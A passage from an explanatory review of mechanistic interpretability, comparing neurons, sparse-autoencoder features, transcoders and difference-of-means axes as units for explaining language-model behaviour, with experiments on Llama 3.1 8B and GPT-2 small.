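The comparison was well matched because it used the same sentences, attribution methods and tests for every type of unit. The SAEs could even include their reconstruction error as a unit. But Arora and colleagues trained no SAEs on the MLP activations, so the comparison does not show whether features learned from those activations would have given still smaller circuits. It also covers only one kind of grammar in simple sentences.

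### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next examined a task with an intermediate step, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first identify Texas and then Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas, one for producing a capital, and one for producing the word "Austin".

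They then multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's first choice of answer, and all except the group for "state" did so in a way that fitted their supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model give the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

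The result is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step toward the answer. It is weaker evidence for the labels of individual neurons, because the researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and chose a separate multiplier for each group. Unlike Srivastav's steering experiment, this one also didn't test equally large changes to random neurons for comparison.

### Mixed tuning with a specific effect

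Some neurons in the agreement circuits were polysemantic. One had negative activity on plural subjects in English and positive activity on what seemed to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "can". It could still help with agreement because the English test sentences contained no Spanish or Portuguese verbs.

The share of a neuron's variance that a feature explains depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a neuron's activation is n = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 1 for plural subjects and x₂ is 1 for some unrelated feature, and both are otherwise 0. If x₁ occurs on 1% of tokens in ordinary text and x₂ independently on 9%, a regression on x₁ explains about 11% of the variance. In test sentences where x₂ is always 0, x₁ explains all of the variance. A description of the same neuron based on ordinary text would mostly be about x₂.

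Unlike regression, attribution also takes account of the neuron's effect, as the score that Han and colleagues used does. If pairs of sentences differ only in the subject's number, and the verb choice depends equally strongly on the neuron in every pair, the average score is simply

attribution = tuning coefficient × effect on the output

The tuning coefficient here comes from the task's own inputs instead of from ordinary text.

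An automatically written description of a neuron can miss the neuron's role in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues calculated attribution scores for 10,000 additions with numbers from 0 to 99. One neuron's score separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly (0.999, where 0.5 is chance), but its description was about the word "and" before lists. This description may be accurate for the text that activates the neuron most, but it gives no reason to expect a role in addition.

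### Small groups of neurons across ordinary text

Circuits for hand-picked tasks don't show how often a small group of neurons is enough to explain a behavior. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without choosing tasks first. They calculated attribution scores in Llama 3.1 8B for ten million prompts, linked neurons that were important together unusually often, and divided the resulting network into groups.

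One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the group's effect by KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities do not change. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99, while setting six random neurons to zero usually had almost no effect. When the researchers instead kept the six neurons and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt, and set the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers to zero, the median divergence was only 0.053. General damage from setting neurons to zero therefore cannot explain the large effect of removing the six.

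No single neuron in the group was essential. With the other neurons in those layers still removed, taking out any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but taking out all six raised it to 4.56. Another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, was much less redundant. Removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When the same group had to account for at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%. The search covered only the last token of each prompt and could have missed many groups, so the true shares may be higher. So far, however, small groups of neurons explain only part of the computation on a minority of prompts.

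### Choosing between the units

Population axes have an advantage when researchers already know the variables. Shi and colleagues describe another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, in which GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Makelov's team calculated an axis for each value of the relevant variables by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for that value. Rebuilding the activations from these axes preserved the model's behaviour, and removing the axes disrupted it.

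SAEs trained on the same kind of sentences came close to these results. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, but the researchers had tuned them less thoroughly, so the comparison was not fully matched. An SAE would be the better choice if the important variables were unknown, since calculating a difference of means requires knowing the variable first.

Neurons and learned features may overlap enough to make choosing between them less of a dilemma. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. Across 13 transcoders, these copies accounted for around half of the activity in late layers. They also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. When each transcoder had about 32,000 entries, 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons.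 With a million entries, copies made up about half of the shared features.

They also compared transcoders with a version of the MLP block that kept only its most active neurons. With an additional trained linear map, this version preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did but reconstructed the block's output less accurately. It was worse on both measures without the map. The baseline is therefore only partly matched, but the result again shows that reconstructing more variance need not preserve more of the model's behaviour.

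The evidence for learned features would be stronger if they reappeared after retraining, were not copies of neurons, and had effects that constrained dictionaries could not match. The two-word phrases are promising candidates because no neurons seem dedicated to them, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these features. Neurons are preferable when a small group of them has a large and specific effect on new text, as the "an" neurons do. An axis is preferable when a variable is spread over many neurons and a push of ordinary size along it changes the variable much more than an equally large push in a random direction. Single coordinates have little special status in the residual stream, so the practical choice there is between axes and learned features.
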